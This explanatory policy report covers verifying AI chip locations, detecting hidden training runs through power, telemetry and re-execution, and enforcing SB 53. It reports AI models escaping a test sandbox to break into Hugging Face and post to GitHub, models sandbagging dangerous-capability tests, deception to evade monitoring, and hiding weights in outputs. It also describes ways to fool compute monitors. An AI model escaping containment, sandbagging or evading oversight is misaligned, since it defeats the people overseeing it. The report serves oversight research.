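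The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment and the signing itself take time. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip look farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make the chip look closer. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the US think tank IAPS, considers timing harder to fake than satellite positioning such as GPS. It finds timing much less precise, but precise enough for export enforcement.

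CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy requires a server very close to the chip. Officials can then usually tell which country a chip is in, but they could miss a move to a warehouse across town.

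Internet addresses are weaker evidence of location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for export to China, through monitoring pages with Chinese internet addresses. The Vanguard USA reports that Lava cautioned that the chips might be elsewhere, because an owner can route traffic through a machine in another country. Rerouting works less well against pings, because the detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away. Extracting the chip's secret key would work better for a smuggler, because a computer in Malaysia with the key could answer quickly while the chip ran in China. The ping method therefore depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

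A chip that doesn't answer a ping may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a badly configured firewall. Avellar notes that ping timing reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. The 600,000 or so H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would not answer while they stayed in their boxes. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can follow a box even if the chips inside aren't running, but only until someone finds the tracker or unpacks the chips.

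Officials can't tell that a chip has failed to respond unless they know it exists and should be responding. IAPS therefore recommends combining the timing check with a central registry of chips. If the registry lists 10,000 chips in Malaysia and 9,400 respond from there, officials can ask about the other 600 by serial number.

### Which method finds more for the money?

CSET assessed whether five types of location check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: visits, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and electronic location methods such as pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

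CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This is a strong result for a simulation, but it depends on assumptions about smugglers' behaviour that are hard to check because most smuggling goes unseen. Feldgoise also acknowledges that pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with visits, especially to follow up suspicious results.

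Avellar suggests a similar order, with electronic checks first and a video inspection or visit if they find an anomaly. This makes sampling easier. An inspector who already has the serial numbers of 600 chips that failed to report can go straight to those chips, then choose others at random to test whether the electronic system reports accurately.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, already does part of this. Customers install a program on their own servers that collects data such as temperature and power use and sends them to Nvidia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official as saying that the company could estimate a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

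Nvidia's tool was voluntary at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because an operator with smuggled chips could decline to install it. Nvidia also can't use the tool to switch a chip off, so it could detect a chip in a forbidden country but not stop it from working.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company will also inspect customers' sites after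 delivery. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing, and Voltgrid News notes that it gave no start date.

The 100,000 chips with the tool installed are far fewer than the 450,000 that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. They also probably include few of the chips officials are looking for, since a buyer of smuggled hardware has no reason to install the tool. The new requirement should help more with chips that start at a legitimate neocloud and later disappear, provided Nvidia compares its sales records with the chips that report.

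It is unclear how well the tool can identify older chips. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, says that every Nvidia data-centre chip has a digital certificate, built in at the factory, that signs the data sent to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works on three generations of chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If TecnoAndroid is right, the tool can't offer that proof for the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, and Nvidia might have to trust what the customer's server reports about them.

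### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to agree to include the act in the annual defence bill, the journalist Eastland reports. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. But as of 4 December, Congress had neither passed this year's version nor released the final text. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the chip measures had changed very little.

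Under the text that Huizenga offered to the House defence bill on 28 June, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a signed statement of the kind described above, a ping-based check or another method that the department finds convincing. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The final wording of these provisions may differ.

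| Time after the act becomes law | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue final regulations and require a mechanism |
| Two years | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

If the act became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to use any mechanism until December 2027. The department would have up to two years after its later assessment to require stronger mechanisms, so exporters might not have to use those until the end of 2030. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), would have required location verification on the chips themselves within 180 days, so an annual visit or a signature would not have been enough.

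The wording also became looser between March and June 2026. The committee's March version required a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", and required the final regulations to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. The June text requires a mechanism only as far as this is consistent with the department's own recommendations, and the regulations "may" include reporting. A reluctant department could therefore require little by recommending little. It could also waive the rules, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification, if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

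The June text does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware, kill switches, or features that stop a chip from working outside a set area. That makes the bill easier for chip companies to accept and lets them use software on existing designs. The department could record each exported chip's location and current user, but would not have to. Without those records, officials would struggle to notice when a chip had stopped reporting its location.

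### Is location checking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview.

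Foster has an interest in the bill, and he acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But less than three weeks after the interview, the company made its own location software compulsory for some customers, which it probably could not have done if the basic technique were infeasible. It is fairer to complain that the technique is untested. The 100,000 installations show that cooperative customers can run the software, but not that it would work against smugglers, who would try to extract keys, hide chips or block the signal.

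China's cybersecurity regulator has raised a different objection. It questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into the company's chips, which Nvidia denies, TRT World reports. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a ping reveals only a chip's approximate region and that operators already collect more intrusive data about each chip. That is true of the ping itself, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects considerably more than a ping needs, so a customer might accept location checks and still object to Nvidia's version.

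Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving incriminating equipment. She contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which include random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. She says she has no legal background, but she is right about the practical problem, because the 95% figure for 59 checks doesn't hold if the owner has a week to refill the racks. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, since the word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits.

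Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Officials could then stop a diverted chip as well as find it, but the requirement would also revive the industry's fear of kill switches.

### The right place and the wrong customer

None of these methods identifies the person using a chip, so they could not establish whether Megaspeed's chips served Chinese companies remotely or whether a data centre is complying with the November export rule. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A data centre in Malaysia could pass a surprise inspection, sign an accurate statement and answer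 every ping within two milliseconds while a company in Shenzhen used all of the centre's chips over the internet.

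## Can an outsider tell what a data centre is computing?

California and New York start to regulate AI developers when a training run passes 10^26 operations, a total that developers calculate themselves. If a developer reports too low a total or doesn't report one, officials need another way to learn that the run took place. Finding the chips doesn't show what they are computing, because the same chips in the same rack could be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

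Most methods are designed to distinguish training, in which the chips repeatedly adjust a model's weights, from inference, in which they run a finished model to produce answers. An outsider also needs to know how much training took place, because only very large runs trigger the duties. In 2026 researchers tested several methods on real chips, and some of the methods detected training almost every time. But those tests used only one or a few chips, and a regulated run takes tens of thousands.

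### How big is a regulated training run?

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40% of that peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, and the threshold works out as:

10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

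A developer with 30,000 H100s would need about 100 days. With 758 H100s, enough to exceed the export trigger for remote access, it would need more than ten years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference in scale to divide the problem into two steps. Inspectors first use operators' reports and physical inspections to exclude sites that cannot support a large training run, then verify that the remaining sites are not carrying one out. A site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so inspectors could reasonably exclude it if it worked alone.

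Monitoring only large data centres might not be enough. A developer could split 30,000 chips across six sites of 5,000 each, and developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone hiding a training run to spread it out like this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

They describe "compute accounting" for the second step. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, an outsider confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. For example, 30,000 H100s provide about 11 million chip-days a year. A regulated run takes 2.9 million, or 27%, so the outsider would have to confirm at least 73% of the chip time. At a site with 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 92%. A hidden run that used the chips more efficiently would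 need fewer chip-days, so a cautious inspector would want to confirm more.

### Electricity and satellite images

Satellite images and electricity bills intrude least on the operator because they already exist and expose almost no trade secrets, but they reveal little about the computation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 of them can draw about 21 megawatts before cooling. A bill of that size suggests a large cluster but doesn't show what it is computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings.

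A meter that takes readings several times a second can reveal more, because the chips in a large training run compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. At that rate, an inspector who checked every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day.

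Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most successful hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also meant using 93–267% more computation to get an equally good model. An operator with plenty of spare chips might accept that. A bigger limitation is that all the power data came from a mathematical model, so nobody knows how well the software would work on a real building's supply. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger a false alarm.

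Researchers have tested sensors attached to individual chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models not used to develop it. They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise on software developed with examples of the others. The software detected training under three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but under the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on a telltale dip in the current raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

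An inspector can't collect examples of every way to disguise forbidden work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained detection software only on permitted work. The operator declares its workloads, the inspector records the chip's current during each one, and the software raises an alarm whenever later readings look different. On one H200 GPU, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

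The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half hour of inference produced no false alarms, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of several an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,400 an hour across 30,000 chips. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, since undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

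If the operator runs some training while the inspector records the permitted work, the method fails without warning because the software then treats training as normal. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording sessions and later test the monitor with work they know to be training. He used a small model with 168 million parameters and did not try one probe on several chips. An operator serving many models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and the inspector would have to record them all.

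### Can a power meter measure how much computation took place?

These experiments identify the kind of work from the pattern of the current. The laws require knowing the amount of work, and total energy use is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most work that could be hidden from a power meter, as a share of everything the chip could have computed in the same period. They measured the quantities needed for the calculation on Nvidia A100 chips.

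Energy sets one limit on hidden work. On these chips, a declared 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved, and the meter cannot tell which. An inspector has to allow for the higher cost, so a cheaper run leaves energy to spare. The cheapest hidden operation, on 8-bit numbers, cost 0.51 picojoules. Time sets the other limit, since hidden work has to fit into whatever capacity the declared work leaves free. The worst case comes when declared work uses 42% of capacity:

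- Energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, plus 0.26 for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, is about 1.16.
- Time: the remaining 58% of capacity, doubled because 8-bit operations run twice as fast, is also 1.16.

So the meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. This is a theoretical maximum, and perhaps no real schedule reaches it. But in a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

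Power readings contain no code or training data, so they reveal less than the operator's own files, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even its weights. A slow meter at the building's supply should be safer for the operator than a fast probe on each chip. The meters and probes are ordinary equipment, but using them to verify a developer's claims is still at the prototype stage.

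### What cloud providers can see

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has to know who rented them, how many and for how long, so that it can bill for them. An official can use those figures to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer that rented 5,000 H100s for 100 days could not have reached 10^26 operations, even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed. A bill for 30,000 H100s over the same period would show only that a regulated run was possible, because the customer may have used the chips for inference.

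To find out which, the provider could check the chips' built-in readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Nvidia's chips report these without slowing the customer's work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second in about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

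With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, most flags would be wrong if very few customers were hiding anything. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs and 50 are secret training runs. At those rates the software would flag 49 of the 50 and about 300 innocent jobs, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. The provider can demand stronger evidence before it flags a job, but then it will miss more secret training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer more alarms and cloud companies to prefer fewer, since the companies would be questioning their own customers.

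The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the software to catch them. The hardest disguises came from a test in which the evader could study how the software worked. The software caught these between 43% and 87% of the time when first tested on them. It caught training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time, because communication between the chips revealed it. That is encouraging for detecting large training runs, although the biggest machines in the study had eight chips.

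A cloud company can rely on these readings because it, not the customer, controls the machine. A government checking the cloud company, or checking a developer that owns its chips, doesn't have that assurance, because whoever runs the computer can send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that case.

A customer could also split a training run among several providers so that none sees the total, much as a company can stay under the export trigger by renting from unrelated operators. Officials would have to combine the providers' records to detect this. They would then hold commercially valuable information about when each developer trains and how much computing power it uses, even if no provider had looked at a customer's code.

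According to Rahman and Tajdari, Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. The US government's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, took a simpler approach and required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations themselves. Billing records already exist, but software for detecting what a data centre is computing is still a prototype.

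### Monitoring the traffic between chips

During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to change the model. An inspector could intercept this traffic with a network tap, a device on the cables between the chips, and compare it with what the operator declared. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could add some taps to existing data centres, but that the strongest ones would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Researchers also have to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

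A tap could expose far more than a power meter, because the traffic can contain parts of the model and its data. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides vet the device and that the analysis stay confidential. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data, of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. An inspector can later use the fingerprint to check that a file is the original without having kept a copy.

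Limiting the traffic is less intrusive than reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, because text passes easily through a slow connection, but they could not exchange training data fast enough to work efficiently as one large cluster. A group of 128 H100s on its own would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations.

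Inspectors would have to visit the data centre and monitor its cables, but they would not need the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to require only minor changes to existing technology. The limits suit a data centre that has promised to run only inference. A developer legally allowed to train large models if it tests them could not accept such limits. Better methods of training over slow connections would also make the limits less effective.

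### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can also test the operator's declaration by repeating some of the work. In 2023, Shavit proposed a version of this for large training runs. The operator records the code, the data, the model and the random numbers it used. The inspector reruns a random sample of the recorded work on a trusted computer and compares the results. An operator that trained a model but claims to have been answering customers will struggle to produce records that match the rerun.

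*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system for catching thieves who smuggle out a model's weights inside its ordinary answers. An isolated server checks a random selection of logged answers by regenerating them with a trusted copy of the model. The selection has to be unpredictable, because a thief who knew which answers the server would check could hide data in the others.

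Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same computation don't always match exactly, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the same additions in a different order can give slightly different answers. If an inspector tolerates small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. The fingerprinting proposal estimates the remaining room for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, a billion tokens could carry about 12 megabytes.

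*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to remove this tolerance. Its experiments predicted the exact output of language models across four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100, as long as the inspector knew certain settings. If operators reported those settings, an inspector could repeat a computation and check that the output matched exactly. This makes checks on inference much more practical, though repeating parts of a frontier training run would require far more computing power and access.

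A successful re-run proves that the operator did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else, so the inspector still needs to measure the total. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that re-running would reduce the worst case for the power meter in their A100 study from 1.16 to 0.34, or to 0.23 if the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as a serious training run probably would. If 0.23 applied to a site with 30,000 H100s, the operator could still hide about two regulated training runs a year.

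Even these figures assume that the inspector knows how fast the operator's chips were running, which no method in use can reliably establish. Without knowing this, re-running barely improves on the meter alone. When the researchers applied every restriction they considered, including assumptions about what kind of work a cheat would hide, the figure fell to 0.059. They have not worked out how to extend the calculation from one chip to a whole data centre.

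Re-running the work puts trade secrets at more risk than any method discussed so far, because the trusted computer needs the model, the code and the data. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both rival governments trust "a tall order". A domestic regulator might find it easier. For example, its staff could repeat the work on the developer's premises so that nothing leaves the building, but they would then have to make sure that the developer had not tampered with the computer.

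### Chips that attest or refuse

A chip can produce a signed statement of what it ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip and sign statements about them. Trying to open the case would erase the secret key needed for signing.

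The processors in a cluster could combine their records into a single statement, such as that a model took less than 10^26 operations to train. An official would learn whether the developer had crossed that threshold, but not the exact total or how it had built the model. So the method that collects the most detail inside the chip could, in principle, disclose the least to outsiders. This holds only if nobody has broken into the system, which Petrie and colleagues want to withstand attacks by governments.

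The processor's owner or a regulator might also set it to block large training runs that lack a valid licence, or to stop a run unless the developer carried out tests along the way. Petrie and colleagues allow for many possible rule-makers, from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. They suggest that processors might have to install an update every three months or so to keep working. The choice of rule-maker matters a great deal because a government that alone controlled the updates could shut down foreign data centres by withholding one.

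Proposed safeguards include making the design public and guaranteeing that some uses can never be forbidden. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If a group of states held the power, they would be slower to abuse it but also slower to agree on rules for new dangers.

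Parts of the technology are already on sale. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, encrypts work on the chip and can verify some facts about it. The full design is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

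### How ready are the methods?

Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers of verification. They expect each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They based their assessment on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues |
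|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip did | Some versions are common; severe security problems remain, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Compare traffic with declared work | Possible to add to existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work accounts for the total | Possible to add to existing chips; technical problems remain, and analysis probably needs trusted computers |
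| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the operator's help | In use for other purposes; effectiveness unclear, and others can't easily check the findings |

The 2026 experiments have since improved the outlook for sensors, but have not removed the need for trusted computers or shown that sensors work across a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart likewise judged that most technical methods needed years of research. They were more hopeful about agreements that let inspectors into the building, because physical access can often make up for missing technology.

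Both studies consider whether one government could catch another cheating, when the other has experts and money to help it cheat. A state regulator investigating an American developer has an easier task. It may be able to demand invoices and cloud bills, and the developer can't easily hide a purchase of 30,000 chips from its own accountants. For some years, ordinary records and an engineer willing to talk will probably be more useful to the regulator than a probe that measures electrical current. The technical methods matter more when the data centre is abroad or its records are unreliable.

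### Safety tests look like ordinary inference

A developer usually tests a model's safety by giving it questions or tasks and recording what it does. This is inference, so the chips do much the same work as when the model serves customers. An inspector might detect a three-month training run from a power meter, but could not use the meter to determine whether the developer spent the following week testing whether the model gives help with biological weapons or serving customers.

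Re-running and attestation can do better because they can tie a test result to a particular model. An inspector could confirm that the published score was genuine and that the developer had tested the model it released, not a safer one. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing models is immature. A developer can also train a model to perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so that it appears harmless. Petrie and colleagues think their hardware might detect such training, but that it would be very difficult to do so without revealing the developer's secrets.

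Baker and colleagues distinguish checking whether a developer followed a technical rule from judging whether the rule reduces the danger. If the rule requires testing a model on 500 questions about biological weapons, an inspector could repeat the test and confirm the score. Someone who knows the subject would still have to read the questions to judge whether they could expose a dangerous model.

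## How is a skipped step found when developers write their own safety plans?

California lets AI developers decide which safety tests to run and which safeguards to use, but the largest developers must publish their plans and keep to them. The law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the evidence about whether a developer kept to its plan is inside the company.

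### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run, according to the unofficial copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

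When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Frontier developers must also report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

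Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do about the danger, how they use outside evaluators and how they manage risks from models that their own staff use. The act addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It sets no danger threshold of its own and requires no specific test.

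When a large developer releases a model, its report must summarise its risk assessments and their results. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report. An engineer in another role who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

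Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer could fail to report an incident without risking that fine.

### What can an outsider check?

| Duty | What the public can see | What stays inside the company or the government |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Whether it is online and covers the ten topics | Whether staff follow it |
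| Publish a report at release | Whether it appeared on time, and the results it gives | Whether the tests took place as described |
| Publish and justify changes to the framework | The new text and the stated reason | Whether practice changed before the text did |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Nothing | The summaries and the assessments behind them |
| Report critical incidents | Anonymised annual figures, starting in 2027 | Which developer reported what, and what went unreported |

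Officials see only a little more than the public. The Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of the internal assessment, but the act does not provide for inspections to check it. A developer that never assessed its internal use might argue that it had nothing to summarise, because the duty applies to "any assessment". That argument would be weak if the developer's own framework promised such assessments, but officials might not discover that it had skipped them.

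In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that these summaries cover the model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards and who is responsible for them. If every summary covered the same topics, officials could at least notice when a safeguard disappeared from one quarter to the next.

Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can't see the full text, but an investigator with legal power to demand records would know it exists.

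### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

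The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The state would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside the existing rules.

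Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the proposal concerned conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not a model that escaped and harmed no other company. KQED describes a separate case where an OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

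### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act also lets developers write their own frameworks, but its registration requirement will give the state a list of companies that owe it filings, which should help officials notice missing documents. California's SB 53 has no such register. New York also requires most incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York has a dedicated office for this work, while California splits it between the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general. In February 2026 the attorney general was still adding AI expertise to his staff, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

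### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI release to get that rating. The model had succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had High capability but could not rule it out.

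Under the framework, a High rating triggers several protections, including safeguards for heavy internal use in case the model deceives its developers or works against them. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation five days after the release in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

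OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had given the same explanation in a system card note, so it had noticed the problem by the time it released the model.

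If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI probably skipped a step. OpenAI's staff were already using the model, and the company monitored that use after the fact, without blocking harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring did not provide protection "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". Anyone could find this admission without access to the company's records.

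OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that hacks well but soon loses track of what it is doing would struggle to sabotage research or copy itself to another computer. But that doesn't show that OpenAI had written the rule that way. OpenAI conceded that the existing text could give the impression that a High rating was enough. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

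Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds for saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.
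- The security company Irregular gave the model a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, and it solved none of them.

OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but concluded that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy properly. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading.

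The ambiguity may help OpenAI less in court than it did in the press. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted before the dispute that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

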